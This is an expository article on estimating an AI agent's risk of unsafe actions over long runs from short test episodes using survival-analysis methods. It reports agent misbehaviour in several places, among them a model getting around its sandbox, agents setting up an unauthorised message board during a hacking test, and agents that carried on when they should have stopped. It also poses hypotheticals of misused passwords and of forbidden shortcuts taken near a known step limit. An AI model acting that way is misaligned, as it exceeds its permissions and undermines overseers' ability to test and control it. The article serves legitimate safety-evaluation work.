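# Predicting Unsafe Actions in Long AI Agent Runs from Short Test Episodes

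## What has to be predicted from short test episodes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Developers usually test an agent's safety in many short trials and count the trials in which it does something forbidden. In real use, the same agent may work for far longer than any trial lasted, so estimating the risk of a long run from short trials requires extrapolation. The terms used to describe this problem come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event happens.

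On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed failures in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had, for example, gotten around the limits of its sandbox. The company paused internal access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and concluded that an evaluation should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment".

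OpenAI gave two reasons to worry about long runs. A persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, even if every step carries the same small risk. Its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which would make late steps riskier than early ones. The post describes cases but gives no rates, so readers can't tell from it how much each reason contributed. The model was also new and unusually persistent, so length alone may not explain what the older tests missed.

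### The event and the episodes

An *unsafe action* here is one that breaks a stated safety limit, such as a rule against deleting email without approval. The event to be timed is the first unsafe action in a run. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, likewise applies hazard rates only to the first failures of units that nobody repairs. Repeated failures need a different kind of rate. The restriction makes sense for agents because an unsafe action can change the agent's situation, for example by giving it a password it should not have.

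Finding the first unsafe action in a log requires a rule. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a runtime safety filter for agents, marks the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazardous outcome, so an action that merely looks suspicious does not count. If the log doesn't show clearly where the unsafe behaviour began, the run stays in the overall count but is left out of the timing data. This can happen when individually acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable result.

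The rule must also specify whether a blocked attempt counts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) expresses the chance of an out-of-scope effect as the chance that the agent makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the environment does not block it. A test sandbox with tighter permissions than the real system can therefore lower the count of effects even if the agent makes just as many attempts.

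Suppose a developer runs an agent through 1,000 *episodes*, which are test runs of at most 50 steps each. In five episodes the agent takes an unsafe action, with the first in each coming at steps 5, 13, 23, 33 and 44 respectively. The other 995 episodes reach step 50 without one. No episode ends for any other reason, such as the agent finishing the task early. Survival analysts call such an ending *competing*, because it rules out a later unsafe action in that run. The developer wants to know the chance of an unsafe action in a *deployment run*, one continuous run in real use, of 5,000 steps.

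These lengths are realistic. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub, the average session has 45.6 tool calls. Bouke lists turn limits of 15 to 150 for safety evaluations with step-level logs. A run of 5,000 steps is long for mid-2026, but OpenAI describes models that may act over days or weeks.

| Episodes | First unsafe action | Exposure (steps) | Episodes still safe | Cumulative hazard so far |
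| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | step 5 | 5 | 999 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | step 13 | 13 | 998 | 0.00200 |
| 1 | step 23 | 23 | 997 | 0.00300 |
| 1 | step 33 | 33 | 996 | 0.00401 |
| 1 | step 44 | 44 | 995 | 0.00501 |
| 995 | none by step 50 | 49,750 | 995 | 0.00501 |

*Exposure* is the total number of steps observed up to and including a first unsafe action, or up to the cut-off if there is none. Here it is 49,868.

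The 995 episodes in the last row are *censored*: the test ended at step 50, before any unsafe action, so we don't know when or whether one would have occurred. NIST calls this Type I or right censoring, and it normally happens when every unit is run for a fixed time. A censored episode is easy to mistake for proof of safety or for a failure to finish. In Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing, so readers can't tell from the published results how many runs were still going safely at each step.

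The *hazard* is the chance of an unsafe action at the next step, given that none has happened yet. All 1,000 episodes were still safe before step 5, and one failed at that step, so the estimated hazard there is 1/1,000. The estimate is 0/999 at step 6 and 1/999 at step 13. Single-step estimates jump around like this whenever events are rare. Adding them up gives a smoother quantity, the *cumulative hazard* H(t), which Rodríguez's *Survival Models* describes as the sum of the risks faced from the start up to time t. *Survival* to step t is the chance of getting that far without an unsafe action, estimated at 995/1,000 for step 50.

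The *test length* τ is 50 steps and the *target length* T is 5,000 steps, so the *extrapolation ratio* r = T/τ is 100.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 agent episodes of 20 steps. At each step, the agent could keep waiting for a larger reward or claim a smaller one and end the episode. The study recorded the step of the first claim, treated episodes that reached step 20 without one as censored, and estimated a separate hazard for each step. Claiming a reward early harms nobody, but the data have the same form as the table above.

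### From hazard to risk

To get through t steps safely, a run has to get through each of them in turn. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, survival is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). Breheny, in *Hazard functions*, shows how this step-by-step product becomes an exponential as the steps get finer, which gives the identity on which every projection rests:

risk by step t = 1 − exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ

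For an agent that moves in whole steps, the formula is an approximation that is very good when each hazard is small. For twenty steps with a hazard of 0.1 each, the exact product gives a risk of 87.8% and the formula gives 86.5%. With hazards near 0.0001, the average in the example, the difference is too small to matter. The formula converts the cumulative hazard of 0.00501 to a risk of 0.5%, which matches the five episodes in 1,000.

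The cumulative hazard, H, is convenient because its value for a long run is the value for the first part plus the value for the rest, whereas probabilities of failure don't combine so simply. H is not a probability, though, and can exceed 1. When H is small, it nearly equals the probability of failure, but an H of 0.5 means a probability of 39% and an H of 3 means 95%.

### Steps, tokens, hours and opportunities

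A hazard is a rate per unit of something, and an agent's run can be measured in several units. In *TraceDance* (2026), which builds agent tests from real usage, the average session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has 52.4 tool calls, 23.7 agent turns and 7.8 turns of input from the user or the surrounding software. If such a session had a cumulative hazard of 0.005, the average hazard would be about 0.0001 per tool call, 0.0002 per agent turn and 0.0006 per input turn. All three figures describe the same risk, so comparing one agent's hazard per tool call with another's hazard per input turn would show a roughly sixfold difference even if the two agents behaved identically.

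The clocks don't advance in proportion to each other, so a conversion factor can't solve this. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers, and found that waiting for the human took up 92.3% of the sessions' clock time. The median session lasted about five minutes, but the average was 8.2 hours because some people left sessions open for days. Nights in which the agent did nothing would lower a hazard measured per hour. The amount of text in the model's context is no better as a clock, because it can shrink. In 9.7% of sessions, the software condensed a nearly full context into a short summary at least once.

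The choice of clock can also change the apparent shape of the hazard. If an agent reads files for its first hundred steps and then starts deleting them, the hazard of a forbidden deletion jumps at step 101 when measured per step, but it may be constant when measured per deletion.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, count "safety-critical opportunities", the points at which the agent could break a given constraint, and consider the chance of a violation at each. If that chance is always at least ε, whatever happened earlier in the run, the chance of at least one violation over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound holds even if the opportunities are not independent.

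In the example, the number of steps therefore seems to be a poor guide to risk. Suppose each 50-step episode had two opportunities, each with a hazard of 0.0025, which gives the observed 0.5%. If that hazard stayed the same, a 5,000-step run would have a risk of about 2.5% with ten opportunities and about 92% with a thousand.

Opportunities for unsafe action come closest to the cause of the harm, but they are hard to count. Someone has to decide in advance what qualifies as one, and an agent that looks for weaknesses in its sandbox creates opportunities that nobody listed. The developer would also have to predict how many opportunities the deployment run will contain.

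Bouke found 17 different units in the 102 evaluations, from the tool call to the minute. When a second reader recoded a sample of thirty, the two readings agreed on the unit in only half of them. Choosing the unit before the test and using the same one for the deployment run would fix this. The running example uses the step as Zhu and colleagues define it, which is one call to the model together with any tool calls that result. Steps can be counted from any detailed log, and the count doesn't rise while the agent waits. A 5,000-step run is rare in ordinary coding work. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 99th percentile was 1,107 steps per session, excluding steps triggered by a user's message.

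### What 50 steps fix about 5,000

The test gives an estimate of about 0.005 for H(50), but with only five failures the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.0016 to 0.012. NIST points out that precision depends mainly on the number of failures observed and much less on the number of units tested. More 50-step episodes would narrow the interval by producing more failures.

They would not help with the rest of the run. The quantity the developer needs is

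H(5,000) = H(50) + (the hazards of steps 51 to 5,000 added together)

and the test contains no observation of the second term, which covers 99% of the run. The size of the test can hide this. Its 49,868 steps of exposure are nearly ten times the length of the deployment run, yet every one of them is among the first 50 steps of an episode.

Two hypothetical agents with the same hazard over the first 50 steps can have very different risks over 5,000 steps. Both have a hazard of 0.0001 at each of the first 50 steps, so no number of 50-step episodes could tell them apart. The first agent's hazard then halves every 50 steps. Its cumulative hazard approaches 0.01, and its risk over 5,000 steps is 1%. The second agent's hazard rises to 0.001 after step 50 and stays there. Its cumulative hazard reaches 4.955, which gives a risk of 99.3%. Cumulative hazard never decreases, so without an assumption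 about the later steps, H(50) implies only that the long run is at least as risky as its first 50 steps, or about 0.5%.

The first agent also shows that a small risk need not become a certainty over a long enough run, though this is commonly assumed. Rodríguez notes that an event is bound to happen only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Shen and colleagues make the same point about agents, whose hazard can be positive at every opportunity yet shrink so fast that the sum stays finite. Data from long runs are needed to determine whether real agents behave this way.

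### One long run or a hundred short ones

Usage totals often don't show how long individual runs are. A total of 5,000 steps could be one run or a hundred separate runs of 50. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how long Codex worked for OpenAI's own staff. For the median employee, it was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, it was about 71 hours per day, which is possible only because several agents were running at once. Such totals can grow without any single run getting longer.

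The short tests can be used directly to predict the outcome of the hundred separate runs. If these runs resemble the test episodes and are independent of each other, the chance that at least one contains an unsafe action is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. This calculation involves no steps beyond step 50. The runs may not be independent, however, since they share a model and perhaps a flaw in their environment. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere between 0.5% and 50%, by the bounds that Bouke gives. Each run must also start afresh, because a run that inherits the files, notes and memory of the previous one is closer to a continuation of it.

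The risk for the single long run is 1 − exp(−H(5,000)), but the developer doesn't know H(5,000). Bouke warns that the chance of an escape somewhere in N runs of K steps is not in general the same as the chance of an escape in one run of N × K steps. For both imaginary agents, the hundred short runs carry a 39% risk, but the single long run carries a 1% risk for one agent and a 99.3% risk for the other. The short runs and the long run carry the same risk only if H(5,000) is 100 times H(50), which means that steps 51 to 5,000 are, on average, as hazardous as the first 50.

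## Extrapolating with a constant hazard

The simplest way to fill in the 4,950 steps that the test never reached is to assume that they are as hazardous as the 50 that it did reach. Every step then has the same hazard p, and the chance of getting through n steps safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

risk over n steps = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This does not require separately assuming that the steps are independent, because p is already conditional on the run having been safe up to that point.

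Statisticians usually write the model in continuous form. With a hazard of λ per step, the cumulative hazard H(t) is λt, a straight line, and the risk by step t is 1 − exp(−λt). This is called the exponential model because survival decays exponentially. For p = λ = 0.0001 and 5,000 steps, the discrete and continuous forms both give a risk of 39.35%.

*Exponential*, a page in NIST's reliability handbook, notes that the exponential distribution is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate. If an agent's hazard is constant, its chance of taking an unsafe action at the next step doesn't depend on how many safe steps it has taken, so it is the same after 4,000 safe steps as at the start. Some physical failures behave this way, such as those that cosmic rays trigger at random. An agent might come close if it met malicious web pages at a steady rate and fell for a fixed share of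 them.

NIST recommends the constant-hazard model for the long middle of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear begins. We can't tell from a 50-step test whether the agent's hazard has become constant.

### Why only total exposure counts

The 1,000 test episodes contain 49,868 steps, of which 5 had an unsafe action and 49,863 did not. If every step has the same hazard p, the probability of this record is

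p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴⁹ ⁸⁶³

The best estimate of p is the value that makes the record most probable. Setting the derivative of the record's log-probability to zero gives 5/p = 49,863/(1 − p), so p = 5/49,868, or about 0.0001003. In general, the estimate is the number of events divided by the exposure.

This calculation does not use the boundaries between episodes. In *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing*, Samaniego and Chong (1999) explain the same property for machines: under the exponential model, the total time on test carries all the information about the average lifetime, and putting more units on test only gets the answer sooner. The same 49,868 steps in a dozen long runs would have given the same estimate, so a developer who trusted the model could choose the episode length based on cost alone.

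Multiplying the hazard by 5,000 steps gives a cumulative hazard of 0.501 and a risk of 39%.

Samaniego and Chong describe how wrong such an estimate can be when the hazard is not constant. In 1961, Zelen and Dannemiller studied a standard test meant to distinguish units with an average life of 1,000 hours from units with an average life of 500, with a 10% chance of error either way. The tester runs 28 units and stops at the 14th failure. If the hazard rises with the square root of a unit's age, the test passes the 500-hour units 46% of the time. If it rises with the square of the age, the test passes them 98.5% of the time. The units run for many hours without failing while the hazard is low, and the test ends before most of them reach the ages when it is high. The agent test stops much earlier, when only 0.5% of the episodes have had their event.

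If the hazard falls during a run, the constant-hazard estimate is instead too high. NASA (2023), in workshop slides on testing electronic parts, treats the constant-rate estimate as an upper bound when the true failure rate is decreasing. The 39% is therefore cautious only if the developer has some reason to think that the agent's hazard falls.

The hazard may rise during a run when a harm takes several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of k milestones that the agent must pass in order, each with probability p per attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the chain within B attempts is roughly Bpᵏ while that number is small. A hundred times as many attempts then carry a hundred times the risk, just as with a constant hazard. If the agent keeps its progress after a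 failure, for example by saving a stolen password to a file for later use, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With only two milestones, a hundred times as many attempts carry ten thousand times the risk, as long as the risk is still small.

### The interval around 39%

Even if the hazard is constant, five events don't determine it precisely. The usual approach treats the number of events as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur at a steady rate. In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) compares many ways of putting an interval around such a count and recommends Garwood's, often called the exact interval.

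For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the expected count at which five or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 1.62. The upper limit is the expected count at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 11.67. Dividing both by the exposure and multiplying by 5,000 gives cumulative hazards of 0.163 and 1.170, and so a risk between 15% and 69%. (The Poisson distribution is itself an approximation here, because an episode stops at its first unsafe action and the exposure is therefore not quite fixed in advance. With only five episodes cut short, this hardly matters.)

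With 50 events in ten times the exposure, the interval would run from 31% to 48%. But this interval accounts only for random variation in the event count. It assumes a constant hazard, so it can become very narrow around a wrong estimate.

Porter also stresses that such an interval describes a measurement. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true risk. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true risk lies between 15% and 69%. That probability would depend on what the developer believed before the test.

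### When the test finds nothing

If all 1,000 episodes had reached step 50 safely, the estimated hazard would be zero, and so would the projected risk for a run of any length. That projection isn't credible, so an upper limit on the hazard is more useful. If the expected number of events is μ, the chance of seeing none is exp(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 2.996. Rounding up gives the *rule of three*, by which the 95% upper limit on the rate after n safe trials is 3/n. Each step is a trial here, so the limit is 3/50,000, or 0.00006 per step. Over 5,000 steps, this limit gives a cumulative hazard of 0.3 and a risk of 26%.

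Drug regulators rely on this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This review of drug-safety methods traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. A developer who wants more than 95% confidence can replace the 3 with a larger number, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for any confidence level. For 99% confidence, the number is 4.6, which raises the limit for the long run from 26% to 37%.

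*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to suites of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57% per prompt. The paper also calculates that a model with a true rate of one in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to a suite of 313 prompts. Likewise, in the running example, an agent with a hazard of 0.00003 would have a 14% risk over 5,000 steps, but would still have a 22% chance of completing all 1,000 test episodes without an unsafe action.

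A test with no unsafe actions has to be very large to show that the risk in a long run is low. To bring the upper limit on the risk of an unsafe action over 5,000 steps down to 1%, the developer would need about 1.5 million steps, or 30,000 episodes, without an unsafe action. This calculation still assumes a constant hazard.

None of this is possible if the developer publishes only a percentage. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't even establish that the count was zero.

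### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The best-known use of the exponential model on AI agents concerns failed tasks, not unsafe actions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that had run agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and describes each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would take, which makes the 50% horizon a half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

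Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the subtasks are equally long and each has the same independent chance of failure, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. The model doesn't depend on how the task is divided, since six ten-minute pieces carry the same total risk as one sixty-minute piece. It suggests that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, because an agent that could repair a failed subtask would not fail the whole task.

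If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Ord checked this against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard also implies that the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or half-life. The agent in the running example, with a half-life of about 6,900 steps, can therefore work for only about 100 steps before its risk reaches 1%.

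Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive" of a constant hazard. He had not formally compared the fit with that of other curves, and the tasks all came from one automatically scored suite. Human success in the same data fell more slowly than a constant hazard would imply. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord also warned in a footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task.

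Ord supported the constant hazard partly by noting that the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months, as they would if progress kept halving a constant hazard. This is weaker support than it seemed because, as Ord adds in the web version of the paper, a hazard of any shape would produce this pattern if progress reduced it by the same factor at every point in the task. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant hazard in favour of a declining one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, although Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that data of this kind can't settle which is right.

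The chain argument's claim that a run must get through every step holds better for unsafe actions than for failed tasks. An agent can sometimes fix a bug it introduced an hour earlier, but it can't undo having taken a first unsafe action. The argument is weaker in assuming that every stretch of the run is equally dangerous. Ord's data can't support that assumption here because they concern failed tasks rather than unsafe actions and use a different measure of time.

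### Runs that end in other ways

The 39% applies to a run that keeps going for 5,000 steps unless an unsafe action comes first. Many runs allowed to last that long would end much sooner, because the agent finishes its task, stops to ask for help or trips a monitor that shuts it down. Bouke gives each competing ending its own hazard: s for finishing the task within the rules, g for stopping safely, d for a shutdown by a monitor and e for an unsafe action. Their sum, h, is the chance that the run ends at the next step.

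For the unsafe action to come at step t, the run must first get through t − 1 steps without ending, which has probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ if the hazards are constant. It then has a chance e of an unsafe action. Adding this up over a budget of K steps gives the *cumulative incidence*, which is the chance that the run ends in an unsafe action within the budget:

risk within K steps = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

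The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step K for any reason, and e/h is the share of those endings that are unsafe.

The test in the running example had no competing endings, but suppose that in real use the agent also has a 0.001 chance of finishing its task at each step. Then e is 0.0001, h is 0.0011, and the risk within 5,000 steps falls from 39% to about 9%. Each step is as risky as before, but the agent takes fewer steps, since only about 0.4% of runs would still be going at step 5,000. If the user gave the agent a new task every time it finished one, it would keep taking steps and the risk would keep accumulating.

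The share e/h alone isn't enough to predict the risk within a limited budget. Bouke gives the example of a ten-step budget in which an unsafe action and a successful finish are equally likely at every step. If each has a hazard of 0.01, the risk is 9%. If each has a hazard of 0.1, the risk rises to 45% because nearly all the runs end within the budget.

The formula can also be turned round to find the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε:

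largest budget = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large, because the risk never exceeds e/h however long the run may last. For the example this gives:

| Tolerated risk | Budget if nothing else ends the run | Budget if runs also finish at 0.001 per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 steps | 105 steps |
| 5% | 512 steps | 725 steps |
| 10% | 1,053 steps | no limit |

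Competing endings add little to the budget at a strict tolerance, because few runs have finished by step 100. All the uncertainty in e also carries over to the budgets. At the upper end of the Poisson interval, the 1% budget in the middle column falls to 42 steps, which is shorter than the test episodes. Bouke presents the limit as conditional on the model, not as a guarantee.

The "no limit" entry is especially doubtful because it assumes that the agent still has a 0.001 chance of finishing at step 3,000, when an agent that has run for that long may have a task it can't complete. If s is zero, the eventual risk is e/(e + g + d). If the agent also never stops by itself and no monitor intervenes, that fraction is 1, so an unsafe action is certain in a run of unlimited length.

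Bouke's review of 22 publicly reported incidents suggests that such runs are a real problem. Six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted limits, and in thirteen the agent carried on instead of stopping. In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, then tried seven more times to give up. A configuration error had disabled the command, so the agent's effective hazard of stopping was zero.

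OpenAI reported another incident, in which agents taking a hacking test set up an unauthorised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts per task, so we can't tell from this ratio whether agents on unsolved tasks were more likely to break the rules at each step or just kept going for longer.

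### Giving up and knowing the budget

An agent giving up at step 20 provides different information from a test cutting an episode off at step 20, even though neither episode contains an unsafe action. A limit that the tester fixed in advance, such as the 20-step limit in the delayed-reward study by Bogdanov and colleagues, does not depend on how an episode is going, so the censored episodes should be no more or less dangerous afterwards than the others. An agent usually gives up for a reason, such as being stuck, and the same reason may affect what it would have done next. Bouke therefore requires censoring to come from the design of the test and counts safe stopping as a separate kind of ending.

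Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 test episodes, the agent gets stuck at step 10 and gives up. If it had continued, its hazard in those episodes would have been 0.001 per step, compared with 0.0001 in the rest. The test measures only the lower hazard, which gives a projected risk of 39% over 5,000 steps. If the developer then deploys the agent with software that tells it to keep going whenever it tries to stop, almost all the stuck runs end in an unsafe action, and the overall risk is 57%. If the agent could still give up, treating those episodes as censored would overestimate the risk, because it would add the risk of steps that the agent never takes.

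Limits on tokens or clock time also need care because they end episodes at different steps, depending on how much the agent writes or how long its tools take. A struggling agent may well use more tokens and time.

Even a fixed limit can affect behaviour if the agent knows about it. For example, an agent told it has 50 steps might be tempted to take forbidden shortcuts only in the last ten, with a hazard of 0.0005 at each. Its risk per episode would be 0.5%, and the constant model would project 39% for 5,000 steps. If the agent behaved the same way in the last ten steps of the longer run, and only then, the true risk would still be 0.5%. The model could also underestimate the risk, for instance if an agent with plenty of steps left explores places it would not have had time to reach in a short test.

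In Bouke's terms, the estimate remains valid for the budget the tester used, but applying it to another budget requires a model of how the agent responds to the number of steps remaining. Bouke proposes testing this by running the same tasks under several budgets and telling the agent the limit in only some runs. Of the 102 evaluations in his audit, 90 don't even state whether the agent knew its budget.

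### What published evaluations record

The audit covers 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. To estimate every hazard in the model, an evaluation must define a unit of exposure, distinguish exhausting the budget from failing, provide step-by-step logs, and keep separate records of unsafe effects, blocked attempts and safe stops. None of the evaluations did all of this. Eighty-seven recorded either an effect outside the permitted limits or a violation of the task's specification, but only 20 also treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. Twenty-six evaluations released step-by-step logs, but six of these released only part of them.

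Even the simple constant-hazard estimate is hard to calculate for the 79 evaluations that merged budget exhaustion with failure. Suppose one reports 1,000 episodes with a limit of 50 steps, 5 unsafe actions and 600 failures. If the failed episodes all ran to the limit, the exposure is about 50,000 steps and the projected risk over 5,000 steps is 39%. If the agent abandoned them after 10 steps on average, the exposure is about 26,000 steps and the projected risk is 62%.

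The count of 79 is approximate because it includes evaluations that never mentioned the distinction, and because Bouke's second reader agreed with the first on this kind of question only about three-quarters of the time. Counting the partial and unclear cases as merged too would raise the count to 90. The finding that no evaluation recorded everything is more certain, since it holds even if every unclear answer is read as generously as possible.

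The evaluation that came closest compared low and high reasoning effort over 840 agent runs. It used fixed limits of 20 and 32 turns without telling the agent about them, and recorded blocked and successful attempts separately, but not safe stopping. It found no unauthorised tool call. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.36% per run, but on Bouke's reading the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have occurred however often the agent tried.

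## Extrapolating with a Weibull hazard

The Weibull model adds one number, the *shape parameter* k, to the constant-hazard model so that it can describe an agent that becomes safer or more dangerous as it works. Engineers widely use the model for the lifetimes of machine parts, some of which tend to break when new and others when worn out.

The model makes the cumulative hazard a power of time:

H(t) = (t/s)ᵏ

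The scale s is a number of steps, and it sets how fast the risk builds up. At step s the cumulative hazard is 1, so the risk by then is 63% whatever the value of k. The hazard itself is the rate at which H(t) grows:

h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)ᵏ⁻¹

If k is 1, the hazard is 1/s at every step, which is the constant-hazard model. The hazard falls during the run if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. NIST's *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives the same formulas with s set to 1.

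Combining the two formulas gives h(t) = k × H(t)/t, so the hazard at any point is k times the average hazard up to that point. The next step is always 60% as dangerous as the average step so far if k = 0.6, and 50% more dangerous than that average if k = 1.5.

### The projection rule

A short test gives an estimate of H(τ), but the developer needs H(T). Dividing one by the other removes the unknown scale:

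H(T) / H(τ) = (T/s)ᵏ / (τ/s)ᵏ = (T/τ)ᵏ = rᵏ

and so

H(T) = H(τ) × rᵏ

In the running example, H(50) is about 0.005 and r is 100. The projection then depends entirely on k:

| Shape k | Hazard at step 50 | Hazard at step 5,000 | H(5,000) | Risk by step 50 | Risk by step 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 | 0.079 | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 39% |
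| 1.5 | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | 5 | 0.5% | 99% |

All three curves predict five unsafe actions in 1,000 episodes by step 50. Within the test, they differ only in when those actions occur. By step 25, the expected number is 3.3 for k = 0.6, 2.5 for k = 1 and 1.8 for k = 1.5. The test had three unsafe actions by that step, which is consistent with any of the curves, so an estimate of k from these data would have a very large error.

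Because the rule uses only the ratio of the two lengths, it gives the same answer in any unit that stays proportional to steps. If an agent wrote 500 tokens at every step, k would be the same whether length was measured in tokens or steps. If its steps grew longer during the run, k would depend on which unit was used.

A Weibull hazard can't both fall and rise during a run, so the model can't describe an agent that is most dangerous at the start and end. The model also makes an unsafe action certain in the long run, even when the hazard falls, because tᵏ grows without limit for any positive k. It therefore can't describe the earlier hypothetical agent whose risk levelled off at 1%. With k = 0.6, the risk in the example reaches 50% after about 186,000 steps, compared with 6,900 for a constant hazard.

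### What could make the hazard fall or rise

An agent's hazard falls if the dangerous decisions come early. Suppose a coding agent finds a file of passwords in its starting folder. It is most likely to misuse them while it is still looking for a way to do the task. Once it has settled on a method that doesn't need them, most of the remaining steps are routine, so runs that are still safe at step 1,000 are already past the period when misuse was most likely.

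One reason for a rising hazard is that agents lose track of instructions. In tests by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed its task while breaking a safety rule in 12.4% of cases when a long conversation separated the rule from the task, but in only 1.0% when the conversation was short or the task description repeated the rule. The tests compared separate conditions and didn't measure how the hazard changes during a run, but a run that keeps getting longer would move from the safer condition towards the more dangerous one.

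Errors can also compound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the coding agent SWE-agent, running on the now old model GPT-4, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after an edit had failed. The paper cautions that task difficulty may partly explain such associations, since a hard task can cause both the first failure and the next. A failed edit isn't an unsafe action, but it could lead to one if the agent tries to escape from its mistake by forbidden means, such as deleting a shared database that it has corrupted. If agents seldom repair their mistakes, more runs will contain an unrepaired mistake at step 1,000 than at step 10, and the hazard will rise.

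Repeated attempts at a blocked goal are a less straightforward case. According to OpenAI, persistence gives an agent extra opportunities, but these don't by themselves raise the hazard per attempt. The hazard per attempt rises only if later attempts are more dangerous than earlier ones, perhaps because the agent has run out of permitted methods or kept something useful from its earlier attempts.

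For an agent that keeps its progress, the risk in the milestone model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues grows as the k-th power of the number of attempts while it is small. This is a Weibull cumulative hazard whose shape k is the number of milestones. If the five unsafe actions in the example had come from a two-milestone process of this kind, k would be 2 and the projection rule would give H(5,000) = 50, which makes an unsafe action all but certain. (The approximation no longer holds at that point, but the risk would be close to 100% anyway.)

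### What follows from direction alone

A developer who has good reasons to expect a falling hazard can bound the risk without knowing how fast the hazard falls. The bound depends on the average hazard, H(t)/t, which is the cumulative hazard divided by the number of steps.

If the average hazard never rises, then H(T)/T ≤ H(τ)/τ. Multiplying by T gives H(T) ≤ r × H(τ), so the constant-hazard projection is an upper limit on the risk.

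If the average hazard never falls, then H(T)/T ≥ H(τ)/τ. Multiplying by T gives H(T) ≥ r × H(τ), so the constant-hazard projection is a lower limit on the risk.

In the example, if the average hazard never rises, the risk over 5,000 steps is between 0.5%, the risk of the first 50 steps alone, and 39%. If the average hazard never falls, the risk is at least 39%, with no upper limit below 100%, because the hazard can rise at any rate after the test. For instance, it could jump after step 50, as it did for the earlier hypothetical agent with a 99.3% risk. To get an upper limit, the developer would have to add an assumption about the later steps, such as a maximum value for the hazard or for k.

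Requiring the average hazard to fall is a weaker condition than requiring the hazard to fall at every step. Barlow and Proschan (1966) define both conditions in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate* and note that if the hazard only rises or only falls, its average does the same. But the average can keep falling even if the hazard sometimes rises. Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.00016 for 25 steps, 0.00004 for the next 25, and 0.00008 from then on. The hazard doubles at step 51, but the average keeps falling because the new hazard is still below the average of 0.0001 over the first 50 steps. The risk over 5,000 steps is 33%, which is within the limit.

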